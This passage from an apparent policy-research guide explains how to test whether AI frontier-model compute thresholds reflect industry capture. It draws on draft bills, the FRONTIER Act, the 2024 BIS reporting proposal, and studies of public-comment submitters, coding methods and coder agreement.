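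In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the company's critics disagreed about its flaws. David Sacks, a technology investor, objected that the draft was too broad. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he questioned whether 10^25 FLOP still marked the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His objection is weaker against the June framework because that framework also includes a size test.

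Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court to block a model, and could do so only if a catastrophe were foreseeable and imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, added that evaluators could certify themselves and that the bill would override state laws on frontier AI. It seemed to him that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

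The June framework had listed court enforcement as an option, so that part was not a retreat. For evaluators, however, the framework had recommended published standards and a possible licensing system. It had also recommended that Congress override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the draft translated the framework into legislative language but did not include everything the company wanted. He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

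Sacks's complaint suggests entry-barrier capture, and Hashim's suggests corrosive capture. Both could be right, since one concerns who the bill covers and the other concerns what the government can do to them. But if either would confirm a theory of self-interest, the theory predicts very little. The draft seems to support Hashim's reading better, because its provisions on enforcement and evaluators protect a company that expects the law to cover it. A low threshold does such a company little harm if the duties it triggers are light. The analyst should therefore record what a firm asks for on the threshold and on the duties together.

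### What OpenAI and open-weight developers want

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews it provision by provision. The proposed law would build on the three state laws and override state rules on the same risks. Once the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had enough expertise and capacity, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, developers could release their models anyway.

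The blueprint gives no threshold for these federal duties. It proposes evaluations "narrowly targeted at the most capable systems" and periodic assessments for developers above unspecified capability thresholds. It also says the law should avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups. Khan replies that the audits and evaluations would act as a tollbooth for a start-up entering the frontier tier. Whether these requirements would protect the largest companies from competition depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance, neither of which the blueprint specifies.

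OpenAI's silence on the number is roughly what the example predicts for firm A. A company far above every plausible threshold would gain little from a modest change, but much from limiting the government's powers and avoiding different rules in each state. The silence is weak confirmation, though, because OpenAI may have left the number out simply because the blueprint sets out general principles. An analyst should code OpenAI's position on the threshold as "none stated", even though it makes detailed requests about the duties.

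Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Ball notes that these developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. A duty to guarantee those safeguards could therefore amount to a ban on open release. An open-weight developer near the threshold would then have a stronger reason to want it raised than a closed developer with a model of the same size would have.

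Other duties may hardly affect open-weight developers. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal for incident reporting relies on developers observing their models in use, which they can't do once other people run the models on their own machines. She regards this as a gap that exempts open models in practice. An open-weight developer would have little reason to fight a threshold that triggered only incident reports, so a prediction about these companies has to specify which duties the threshold triggers as well as where it is set.

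A firm's preference also depends on how revenue is defined. A large advertising or retail company that gave its models away might earn little from AI and tens of billions from everything else. California counts the total revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so the company would have the stricter duties. Anthropic's framework counts only AI revenue, and would cover such a company only through its research spending. The company should prefer Anthropic's definition if its research spending is below the framework's limit, and be indifferent if it is above.

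Some proposals would base the trigger on the company rather than the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for regulating companies according to features such as their annual spending on AI research or compute. Ball also prefers to regulate companies, partly because a fixed compute threshold eventually covers smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A spending trigger would favour an efficient developer that builds a strong model cheaply, and would cover a large spender even if its models were mediocre.

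### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed federal thresholds so far. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with support from both parties. One of its sponsors said that not every developer should face the same regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill therefore has three tiers. The lowest uses the same compute test as California's definition of a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows that framework. A licensed outside organisation must also assess whether a very large frontier developer's precautions are adequate.

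| Source of the test | Compute threshold | Revenue and spending test |
|---|---|---|
| California's law, large developer | 10^26 | over $500 million revenue in a year |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 10^25 | over $500 million AI revenue *or* over $1 billion research spending in a year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 10^26 | over $50 million revenue *and* at least $1 billion AI spending, over three years |
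| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | 10^26 | over $5 billion revenue *and* at least $10 billion AI spending, over three years |

A firm's interest can change from one forum to another, as the figures in the bill's July text show. Firm D, with revenue of 300 million dollars a year, is below California's revenue threshold. Under the federal bill, its revenue over three years would be 900 million, far above the 50 million threshold, so whether it counted as large would depend on the spending threshold. Firm D might therefore defend the revenue threshold in California and ask for a higher spending threshold in Washington.

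Firms also gain or lose depending on whether a threshold joins its criteria with "and" or "or". A new laboratory that spends 1.5 billion dollars a year on research and earns almost nothing would meet Anthropic's size test but escape the stricter tiers in both California and the federal bill because its revenue is too low. That laboratory should want "and", whatever it thinks of the numerical cutoffs.

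The July text would let the responsible official at the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but never lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and use notice and comment to change them. That process would produce a public file of comments, but the official could not grant a safety group's request for a lower threshold. Any change would relieve some developers, even if the official gave their comments no special weight. An analyst would therefore have to look for evidence of capture in how far and how often the thresholds rose, or in how Congress came to adopt the one-way rule.

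### Predictions to test against the submissions

A firm might support strict rules to raise its rivals' costs or out of real concern about risk, so support alone cannot show which motive it has. Either motive would also lead a large firm to want D covered, since D is a competitor with a powerful model. The two motives predict different positions on C, whose model is well behind the frontier. A firm that wants to burden competitors should want C covered, but a firm worried about catastrophe has much less reason to. The motives also predict different positions on duties that would cost the firm more than its rivals, which only a firm concerned about risk should support.

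The table gives a starting prediction for each type of firm, which the analyst should adjust for the particular rule. If a prediction proves wrong, the analyst may have misjudged the firm's costs or plans, so the original prediction should stay on file next to any correction.

| Firm | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Its largest model lies between the current threshold and a proposed higher one | It asks for the higher threshold, or a way of counting compute that frees it | It asks to keep or lower the threshold |
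| Its next model will cross the threshold | It asks for automatic increases or a later start date | It supports a fixed threshold and an early start |
| Its models are far above every proposed threshold | It concentrates on the duties, enforcement and state laws | It makes a detailed case for a modest increase in the threshold |
| It is large and wants to raise smaller rivals' costs | It asks for a low compute threshold and opposes exemptions by size | It supports exemptions that free its smaller rivals |
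| Its models are above the compute threshold but its revenue is just under the revenue threshold | It defends the revenue threshold or asks for a higher one | It asks for stricter duties regardless of revenue |
| It releases open weights and is near the threshold | It asks for a higher threshold or an exemption from duties it cannot perform after release | It accepts those duties at the current threshold or a lower one |
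| It is mainly concerned about risk | It supports strict duties even where they cost it more than its rivals | It supports strict duties in general but opposes those that would cost it most |

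## Counting and classifying the submitters

Testing the predictions requires a full set of submissions and a rule for classifying the submitters. Choices about both can change industry's share of the same consultation from a few percent to more than half. A reader who sees only one figure can't tell which choices produced it.

### Building the file

An American agency normally keeps submissions in a docket, a folder for one proposed rule or one request for information. Most dockets are on regulations.gov, but some agencies use their own sites. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments from 44 federal agencies and had to write separate download programs for 16 systems. They retrieved almost everything the agencies had published, but only about 71 percent of the comments were usable after processing, because some records were unreachable and some PDFs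 unreadable. For the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's guidance on AI, 43 percent were usable. These losses may not be random, since organisations tend to attach PDFs while many individuals type into a web form.

Some submissions never appear online. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) had to request 146 comments under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. An analyst may also need to file a records request to get the responses to California's form.

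Submissions that organisations post on their own websites before the full set is published can be read for their arguments, but they can't be used to count submitters because they leave out everyone who preferred not to publicise a request. When the White House asked for views on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* summarised submissions that groups had released or agreed to share, while more than 8,000 were still unpublished.

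Even the official file may be incomplete. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the government's page for the Action Plan, has 10,068 responses, but officials had already removed "duplicative or non-responsive submissions". People outside the government therefore can't tell from the page how many copies of a campaign letter arrived or who organised the campaign.

### Two shares for the same businesses

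Tran and colleagues assembled the largest collection of comments on federal AI policy so far. They searched for federal notices that mentioned AI and kept 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets came from ten agencies, and the team discarded most of the comments.

| Stage | Comments |
|---|---|
| Received | 13,698 |
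| Left after removing those under two pages | 3,246 |
| Left after removing unreadable files, supplementary documents and duplicates | 2,664 |
| Of these, from business | 709 |

Business sent 709 of the 2,664 comments that Tran and colleagues kept, or 26.6 percent. Those 709 comments are only 5.2 percent of the 13,698 received. Someone could argue that business did or did not dominate by choosing which percentage to quote.

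The lower figure is a minimum. Individuals sent 8,327 of the 10,452 comments that were under two pages, but Tran and colleagues had no information on who sent the other 2,125. Some may have come from small firms. If all of them did, business sent about 21 percent of everything received. The true share is probably much closer to 5 percent, because these comments had a median length of 113 words, about a paragraph.

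The first percentage approximates business's share of the texts that an official would have to work through, and the second its share of everyone who wrote. The first is more useful for assessing a claim of capture, since agencies respond mainly to detailed comments. But it relies on page length, which is only a rough test of substance. Spangher and colleagues classed nearly one in ten comments from individuals as technical, and an engineer needs less than a page to point out that a draft counts training compute wrongly. It is safer to sort the short comments quickly by hand before dropping them.

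Neither percentage measures the firms that AI rules would bind, because "business" means any company. Tran and colleagues classified each organisation by its main economic activity, using the standard federal industry codes. One near-duplicate letter they reproduce came from the owner of a small animation business, who accused OpenAI and Google of threatening thousands of small firms by taking artists' work. They removed it as a duplicate, but an original letter from the same person would have been counted as "business", like OpenAI's. The AI tool that assigned the codes was right in 84 of 100 test cases, so a gap of a few percentage points between two types of submitter may come from classification errors.

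### What business commenters cite

Tran and colleagues also measured how much evidence each comment contained. They extracted about 26,500 citations and compared types of submitter, controlling for comment length.

| Type of submitter | Citations compared with business, at equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society | 2.3 times |
| Government | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
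| Individual | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited websites far more than research, official documents or law. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations. In the Dodd-Frank study, comments with more legal citations shared more text with the final rule, so an analyst who doesn't classify trade associations as "industry" may leave out the industry's most effective submissions.

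Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference in self-citation between types of submitter, although they had expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies do in public health consultations. Thirty-eight organisations made 55 percent of all the self-citations: 13 civil-society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

These results bear on the theory of information capture, which Tran and colleagues take from the law professor Wendy Wagner. The theory is that regulated firms gain control of a decision by submitting more technical information than anyone else can. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that public comments alone work this way. They think any danger comes from the few organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, whatever their sector.

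Spangher and colleagues studied comments on all kinds of federal rules and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their data, 63 percent of industry's claims were economic and 67 percent of law firms' claims were legal, while individuals' concerns were scattered. They say this confirms Wagner's theory, because agencies have to address economic and legal arguments. But firms may make economic arguments simply because they bear the costs of the rules.

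The evidence from Tran and colleagues is more direct but also inconclusive. Wagner's theory concerns the total volume of information, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. Citations are also a poor measure of a firm's information advantage, because a developer that describes the cost of its own training runs has nothing to cite, and no one else can check the figures. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used each citation, do not know what was on the cited websites, and could not measure any effect on regulators because many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

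### One file, three counts

Several groups sorted the same 10,068 responses to the AI Action Plan, and their counts show how far classification alone can change a result. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), from the think tank IFP, attributes 9,313 of the responses, about 93 percent, to individuals. About 40 percent of these individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, and around 95 percent wrote about copyright. IFP counted 721 submissions from organisations. *AI in every home*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives 755, the number left after subtracting IFP's individuals from the total.

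In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the submissions into three groups. They discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or vague, which left 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "civil society". By their count, civil society sent 97 percent of the remaining responses.

The percentage is so high because the civil society category is broad. Carvão and colleagues included individuals, universities and advocacy groups, but also state and local governments, every trade association, and large companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. They also manually moved one non-profit made up of technology companies from Big Tech to civil society. Before choosing a model to classify the full file, they compared two, which agreed on the type of institution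 about 99 percent of the time. That shows the rules were easy to apply, but they still put banks and civil rights groups in the same category.

The 265 technology companies are 2.8 percent of the responses that Carvão and colleagues kept, but about 35 percent when measured against IAPP's 755 organisations. Including the trade associations that represent them would raise that share.

Carvão and colleagues also read 45 submissions closely to see what each group wanted. Most of the industry asked for light regulation and for federal law to override state law. Among these companies, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while Microsoft and IBM favoured voluntary standards that would build trust. Unlike most of the industry, Anthropic asked for mandatory tests of models that could threaten national security. Venture capital firms were the most opposed to regulation. Advocacy groups wanted bias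 audits, legal redress and public oversight, and tended to welcome state laws.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the letters with those in the finished Plan. Individuals worried about how AI would affect people's lives, while other submitters wrote more about developing the technology. The Plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. This overlap may not be evidence of capture, because the government had stated its aims before anyone wrote in. Its request for comments said that the Plan would sustain American dominance in AI and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. The Plan would probably have shared topics with the industry's letters even if officials had read none of them.

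How a government runs a consultation also affects who responds. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares three countries, reports that individuals sent 36 percent of the submissions to an Australian consultation on AI, firms 24 percent and non-profits 14 percent. It attributes the differences between countries to the governments' outreach, the design of the consultations and local concerns about AI. A high industry share may therefore mean only that few other people heard about the consultation.

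### Trade associations, start-ups and academics

Trade associations should have their own category, which an analyst can include in the business total or leave out. A single developer may send its own submission and also belong to three associations that write in, so including them can count the same interest four times, while leaving them out can miss a company that comments only through its association. The analyst should list each association's members and note which of them the threshold would cover. Law firms raise a similar problem because they usually write for a client. Their comments belong in the client's category if they name the client, and under "client unknown" if they don't.

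"Big Tech" is also a poor category for studying a threshold. The 16 companies that Carvão and colleagues put in it include Lockheed Martin, Uber and Verizon as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their "Small Tech" group combines start-ups, the venture capital firms that invest in them, and established software companies such as Workday. Workday supported the government's voluntary risk framework, while the investors attacked compliance rules. Size does not show which side of a threshold a company is on. It is better to sort companies by the positions the analyst used to make predictions: above the current threshold, between the current and proposed ones, likely to cross soon, or unaffected.

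Academics often have more than one affiliation. Carvão, for example, is a senior fellow at Harvard, a former IBM executive, a start-up adviser and a venture capital investor, as his paper discloses. A submission from someone with a similar career could plausibly count as academic, industry or individual. The simplest rule is to classify each submission by the person or organization it represents, and to record the author's employer, grants and investments separately. Carvão and colleagues followed the first half of this rule when they moved a Microsoft engineer's personal comment out of the Big Tech category. The second half matters because an analyst who had not recorded employers would miss the pattern if forty engineers from one company commented in the same week.

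Civil-society groups do not all favor regulation. Imbue's *NTIA RFC analysis*, an AI company's review of comments to a US telecommunications agency, found that non-profits and academics mostly wanted enforceable legal standards, while companies preferred to regulate themselves. The exceptions were non-profits and research groups whose mission is to limit government. A file with 30 companies and 30 non-profits is unbalanced if 20 of the non-profits oppose regulation on principle. The analyst can't see this from the categories alone, and so has to code the submitters' positions before calling a file balanced.

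### Non-profits with corporate donors

A non-profit may also have received money from a company with a stake in the rule. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) tested whether such gifts are connected with what non-profits tell regulators. They combined comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies. The data covered 892 firms that had commented on a rule and about 11,000 non-profits that had both commented and received a grant from at least one of these foundations.

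Companies naturally give to groups that work in their field, so a simple comparison of funded and unfunded non-profits would prove little. Bertrand and colleagues instead followed each pair of firm and non-profit over time. In simplified form, they estimated

C = β × D + (pair effect) + (year effect)

C records whether the firm and the non-profit commented on the same rule in a given year, and D records whether the firm's foundation gave the non-profit money in that year or the year before. The pair effect controls for any lasting closeness between the two, so β measures how the chance that they comment on the same rule changes after a donation.

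On average, a pair had a 0.175 percent chance of commenting on the same rule in a given year. A recent donation was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76 percent of that average. Under the strictest controls, the increase was 46 percent. Donations made in the year after a comment showed no such link.

After a donation, the two organisations' comments on the same rule also became slightly more similar in content, by about 6 percent of a standard deviation, though the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the donor firm's comment than to other firms' comments.

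Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Non-profits may change their comments in return for money, or firms may give money to non-profits that already agree with them, which can then afford to comment. One of their examples fits either explanation. In 2010 Bank of America's foundation gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a non-profit that works for affordable housing and credit. The next year the bank and the institute both argued for looser terms in a rule that made lenders keep part of the risk on their mortgages. The institute had its own reason to fear high down payments, which it thought would keep poorer families from buying homes, and Bertrand and colleagues do not allege deception. Even if the institute already agreed with the bank, an official who did not know about the grant could mistake its comment for independent support.

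In an average year, almost a quarter of the comments from these non-profits concerned rules on which one of their donors had also commented. For 13 percent of the comments, that donor had given recently. These shares are too large to ignore, but most of the comments had no such connection, so classifying every non-profit with a corporate donor as "industry" would overcorrect. A better rule is to leave the non-profit in its category and record any money it received from an affected firm in the year of the submission or the year before.

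This record will be incomplete for AI. Bertrand and colleagues could not trace companies' direct gifts or executives' personal ones, and they suspect that firms use those routes when they most want to avoid notice. They note that older and larger companies are more likely to have foundations, so the tax records may miss much of what a young AI developer gives. The same check should apply to groups that want stricter rules. A safety organisation whose main donor owns shares in one developer may have an interest in how a threshold affects that developer's rivals.

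### Campaign letters and AI-written comments

Form letters from mass campaigns can far outnumber the other submissions in a file. The Federal Communications Commission accounts for 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments that Spangher and colleagues gathered, and one 2017 dispute over internet regulation drew about 25 million.

Tran and colleagues removed campaign letters by comparing every pair of comments within a docket and flagging those whose text was more than 90 percent alike. They checked all 47 near-duplicate pairs by hand and found only trivial differences. Bertrand and colleagues instead counted everything one organisation sent on a rule in a calendar year as one comment, including any letter campaign it led. This second method suits a study of influence better because it keeps the organiser in the count. The number of copies belongs in a separate column, as an indication of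 how many people cared enough to sign. Industry coalitions organise campaigns too, so it is a mistake to class campaign letters automatically as the voice of the public.

Language models make letter-writing campaigns harder to detect. A test for similar wording finds copies, but a model can rewrite one letter in a thousand ways, and each version would pass as a separate comment. To catch these, an analyst has to compare the claims in the letters and details such as the time of submission. Even then, a thousand people who used the same chatbot independently could look like a campaign.

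Using AI models to draft submissions may also change what a consultation file contains. Spangher and colleagues asked several models to comment on proposed rules from 558 dockets and compared the results with what people had written. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched a human one. Where a model and a person addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government or industry and least often with labour unions. GPT-5-mini opposed a proposal in 5 percent of its claims, compared with 30 percent for people, and usually suggested modifications instead. These models are well behind today's best, and people who ask for help with a comment normally tell the model what they think. Still, a file full of lightly edited AI drafts might make the public seem less opposed to a proposal than it is.

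The tools could shift the mix of submitters towards ordinary people or towards established organisations. Arsenault and Kreps (2026) point out in *Whose voice counts?* that the tools may help ordinary people understand dense proposals and respond to them, but that organisations already active in rulemaking may be better placed to use them.

### Reporting the shares

The rules suggested so far fit in one table. Each submission gets one category, and any other detail that might matter goes in a separate field so that another analyst can regroup the submissions.

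| Submitter | Category | Record separately |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains AI models | AI developer | Its position relative to the threshold |
| Any other company | Other business | Whether it supplies, uses or opposes AI developers |
| Trade association | Trade association | Members that the threshold would cover |
| Law firm or consultant | The client's category, or "client unknown" | The firm's name |
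| Non-profit or think tank | Civil society | Recent money from affected firms and their owners |
| University or academic centre | University | Grants and industry posts |
| Employee or academic writing personally | Individual | Employer, grants and investments |
| Public body | Government | Level of government |
| Mass campaign | The organiser's category | Number of copies |

A single percentage is not enough to describe the submitters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a consultation on a compute threshold receives 400 submissions. Twelve come from developers near or above the threshold, 38 from other companies, 20 from trade associations, 15 from non-profits with recent funding from a developer, 35 from other non-profits, 20 from universities and 10 from public bodies. The other 250 come from individuals, 200 of whom sent an identical letter that no organisation has claimed.

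| Definition of industry | Share of all 400 | Share after merging the 200 letters | Share of the 150 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers near or above the threshold | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| All companies | 13% | 25% | 33% |
| Companies and trade associations | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| The same, plus non-profits with developer money | 21% | 42% | 57% |

Industry has a majority in only one of the twelve cells, and that cell assumes that every non-profit with developer money speaks for its donor. An analyst who calls this file "dominated by industry" should say which cell supports the claim. A conclusion that holds in most of the table is fairly safe. Analysts should take the same care when citing Yackee and Yackee's finding that business influence grew with businesses' share of the comments, because a share calculated on a different basis is not comparable to theirs.

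The analyst should report the number of different organisations as well as the number of submissions. The 2,664 comments in Tran and colleagues' study came from 1,799 commenters, because some wrote to several dockets.

Even a careful breakdown of submitters shows only who had the means and motive to write, not whom officials listened to. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote about the AI Action Plan raised copyright, as did many organisations, but IAPP found that the finished Plan did not mention copyright. Only a few organisations had asked for measures against "woke AI", yet the White House made them a top priority.

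## Coding the requests and comparing them with the drafts

An analyst has to know what each submission requested to judge whom officials listened to. This requires a codebook, a fixed list of questions to answer for every submission and every version of the rule. The questions have to cover more than whether a submission asks to raise or lower the threshold, because a company can escape a rule without anyone changing the number. It may ask the regulator to count less of its training compute, to exempt its type of model, or to make the duties so light that being covered hardly matters.

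### A codebook for thresholds

Six features cover most of what a submitter can ask for.

| Feature | Question for the coder | Example of a request that loosens the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number | How high is the threshold? | Raise 10^25 FLOP to 10^26 |
| Metric | Does it measure compute, capability, revenue or a combination? | Add a revenue test that developers must also meet |
| What counts | Which computation or revenue goes into the total? | Leave out reinforcement learning |
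| Exemptions | Who escapes the duties despite crossing the threshold? | Exempt open-weight models |
| Updating | Who may change the threshold, how often and in which direction? | Allow increases only |
| Duties | What must a covered developer do, and by when? | Report once a year instead of every quarter |

For each feature, the coder records the request, the reason given for it, any fallback position, and a short quotation that supports the coding. The coder also records whether the request would make the rule looser or stricter, judging by who would be covered and what they would have to do. Some requests have no clear direction, so "unclear" should be an allowed answer.

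"Keep the draft" and "none stated" need separate codes. A group that writes to defend a draft can lose, and the analyst will want to count that loss. A company that doesn't mention a feature may not be content with it.

It is best to settle the codebook before reading the final rule and, where possible, to hide the submitters' names from the coders. A coder who knows that a vague paragraph came from a large developer and that the threshold later rose may well read the paragraph as a request for a higher threshold.

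### The 2024 US reporting proposal

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) is a good test of the codebook. The Bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, wanted companies to report large training runs and computing clusters. It asked for comments on the thresholds, the reporting schedule and the handling of sensitive data.

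| Feature | The Bureau's proposal |
|---|---|
| Number | More than 10^26 operations in a training run, with a separate limit for clusters |
| Metric | Compute |
| What counts | Any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning |
| Exemptions | None by size or revenue; a separate survey for biological models above 10^23 |
| Updating | By the Commerce Department, in either direction |
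| Duties | Quarterly notices of runs planned for the next six months, then answers to the Bureau's questions within 30 days |

Some details mattered as much as the number. The Bureau counted a multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two operations. These steps make up nearly all the work in training, so counting each as one operation would have roughly halved every developer's total. That would have had the same effect as doubling the threshold, without changing the written figure of 10^26. The proposal also didn't explain whether a developer had to add up separate runs on the same model. A developer with two runs of 6×10^25 would have wanted the Bureau to count them separately, because together they exceed 10^26.

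The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business association, made no request about the number. It asked for annual instead of quarterly reports, clearer guidance, and a guarantee that the reports would stay confidential. It argued that the Bureau had underestimated the work. The Bureau had estimated 5,000 hours a year in total and expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The Chamber divided 5,000 by 15 and described the result, 333 hours, as the most that the Bureau thought any company would need. It is actually the lowest average consistent with the estimate, because fewer companies would mean more hours for each. Coding the reason separately from the request lets the analyst check later whether officials accepted the argument or made a change on other grounds.

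In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), asked the Bureau to replace the compute threshold with one based on performance. It argued that some models trained with little compute could be more dangerous than some trained with a lot. The change would have exempted some developers and covered others, so a coder would record its direction as "unclear". The Center also asked for adjustments to the reporting duties for open-source models, and a coder would record that request as "looser".

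On the other side, Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The recommendations included more extensive quarterly reports, a confidential channel for AI company workers to pass on information, and a registry of chips.

A count of requests to raise or lower the threshold would include none from the Chamber or the Center, although one wanted lighter duties and the other wanted a different kind of threshold. The codebook also shows that the Chamber and the Institute disagreed about quarterly reporting.

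The Bureau appears never to have issued a final rule. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a record of the federal documents filed under the proposal's docket number, lists only the proposal. A final rule could carry another number, but the Bureau proposed the rule to carry out President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as repealed.

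An abandoned rule can produce a misleading score. The Bureau proposed four reports a year, the Chamber asked for one, and companies ended up with none after a new president revoked the order behind the scheme. A simple measure would count the Chamber as a winner, because none is closer to one than four is, but the revocation can be explained without the Chamber's letter. The analyst should code the outcome as "abandoned" and keep it separate from changes between a draft and a final rule.

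### How reliably people and models code requests

Two careful readers can code the same letter differently, so a study should report how often its coders agreed. Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two people each code 80 percent of the requests as looser and 20 percent as stricter. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, corrects for this:

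κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders agree on 90 percent of the requests, κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agree no more often than they would by chance.

One way to avoid the problem is to use answers that the submitters coded themselves. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) studied the European Commission's 2020 consultation on the ideas that became the AI Act. They kept 505 of the 1,216 contributions, leaving out private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anyone who gave no identity. Submitters had rated the importance of various mandatory requirements from 1 to 5 in the Commission's questionnaire, and Tallberg and colleagues averaged six of these ratings for each submitter.

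| Type of submitter | Average support for strict requirements (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Business | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted looser rules than everyone else but still rated mandatory requirements as important. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Technology companies scored 4.06, which was not significantly different from the score for other businesses.

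These figures required no interpretation of text, so the study has no coder agreement to report. But the questionnaire could only reveal views on what it asked about. Its six questions concerned matters such as human oversight, record keeping and the quality of training data, and none asked which models a rule should cover. Ticking "very important" also doesn't commit a company to anything. To study views on a compute threshold, an analyst still has to read what people wrote.

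Language models can do much of the reading, but they are better at identifying a comment's position than its main argument. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about what food shops must stock if they accept federal food benefits. Checked against 150 comments that the researchers had labelled, the models were right about whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 91 to 96 percent of the time. When the models had to identify the main argument from a list of 17 categories written by experts, accuracy ranged from 41 percent for the weakest model to 70 percent for the best.

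The four models also often chose different categories. They all chose the same one for only 1.4 percent of comments without the list and 29.9 percent with it. Najera and colleagues think the list hides more disagreement than it resolves, because many comments make several arguments at once. Human coding isn't a fixed standard either, since a person who labelled 40 of the comments changed more than half of those labels after seeing the models' answers. The study covers one rule, and stronger models have since appeared, but its warning also applies to coding submissions about thresholds. A model might correctly code the Center for Data Innovation as critical of the 2024 proposal and still confuse its objection to the metric with its request about open-source models.

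Narrower questions seem to help. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) used a model to decide whether a comment addressed a particular obligation in a rule and, if so, whether the comment supported the obligation, opposed it or suggested a change. On a test set of 100 comment-obligation pairs, the model's agreement with each of the two authors had a kappa of 0.82 on whether the comment addressed the obligation and about 0.70 on its position. The two authors agreed with each other almost perfectly. This is a reason to ask a model six specific questions about a threshold rather than ask it what the submitter wants.

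It also helps to require a quotation for every answer. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a model to find the topics in 4,322 submissions to an EU consultation on consumer protection online. The model had to copy a passage from the submission as evidence for each topic, and 99.1 percent of the 20,951 passages matched the source. The model therefore rarely invented quotations, but the passages may not have supported the topics, and they leave a systematic test of topic quality to future work. They also coded the topics submitters discussed, not what submitters wanted.

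The way Bertaglia and colleagues prepared their documents would be risky for studying thresholds. To filter out page numbers and broken text before the model processed a PDF, their software scored each paragraph and skipped those with low scores. Paragraphs lost points for being short or containing many digits. The researchers found that this worked badly on tables, itemised recommendations and short formulaic statements. A line such as "Replace 10^25 with 10^26" may be the most important in a document, but it would score low because it is short and has many digits.

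Most AI thresholds attract few enough detailed submissions for two people to read them all. A model is then most useful as a check on their coding, with both people rereading the text wherever its codes differ from theirs. The analyst should report kappa separately for each feature, because coders who easily agree on a threshold's number may still disagree widely about what counts towards it.

### Preference attainment

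Once the requests and drafts are in the same codebook, the simplest measure of response is preference attainment. The analyst places the draft, the request and the final rule on one scale and calculates how far the rule moved towards the request:

attainment = (final − draft) / (request − draft)

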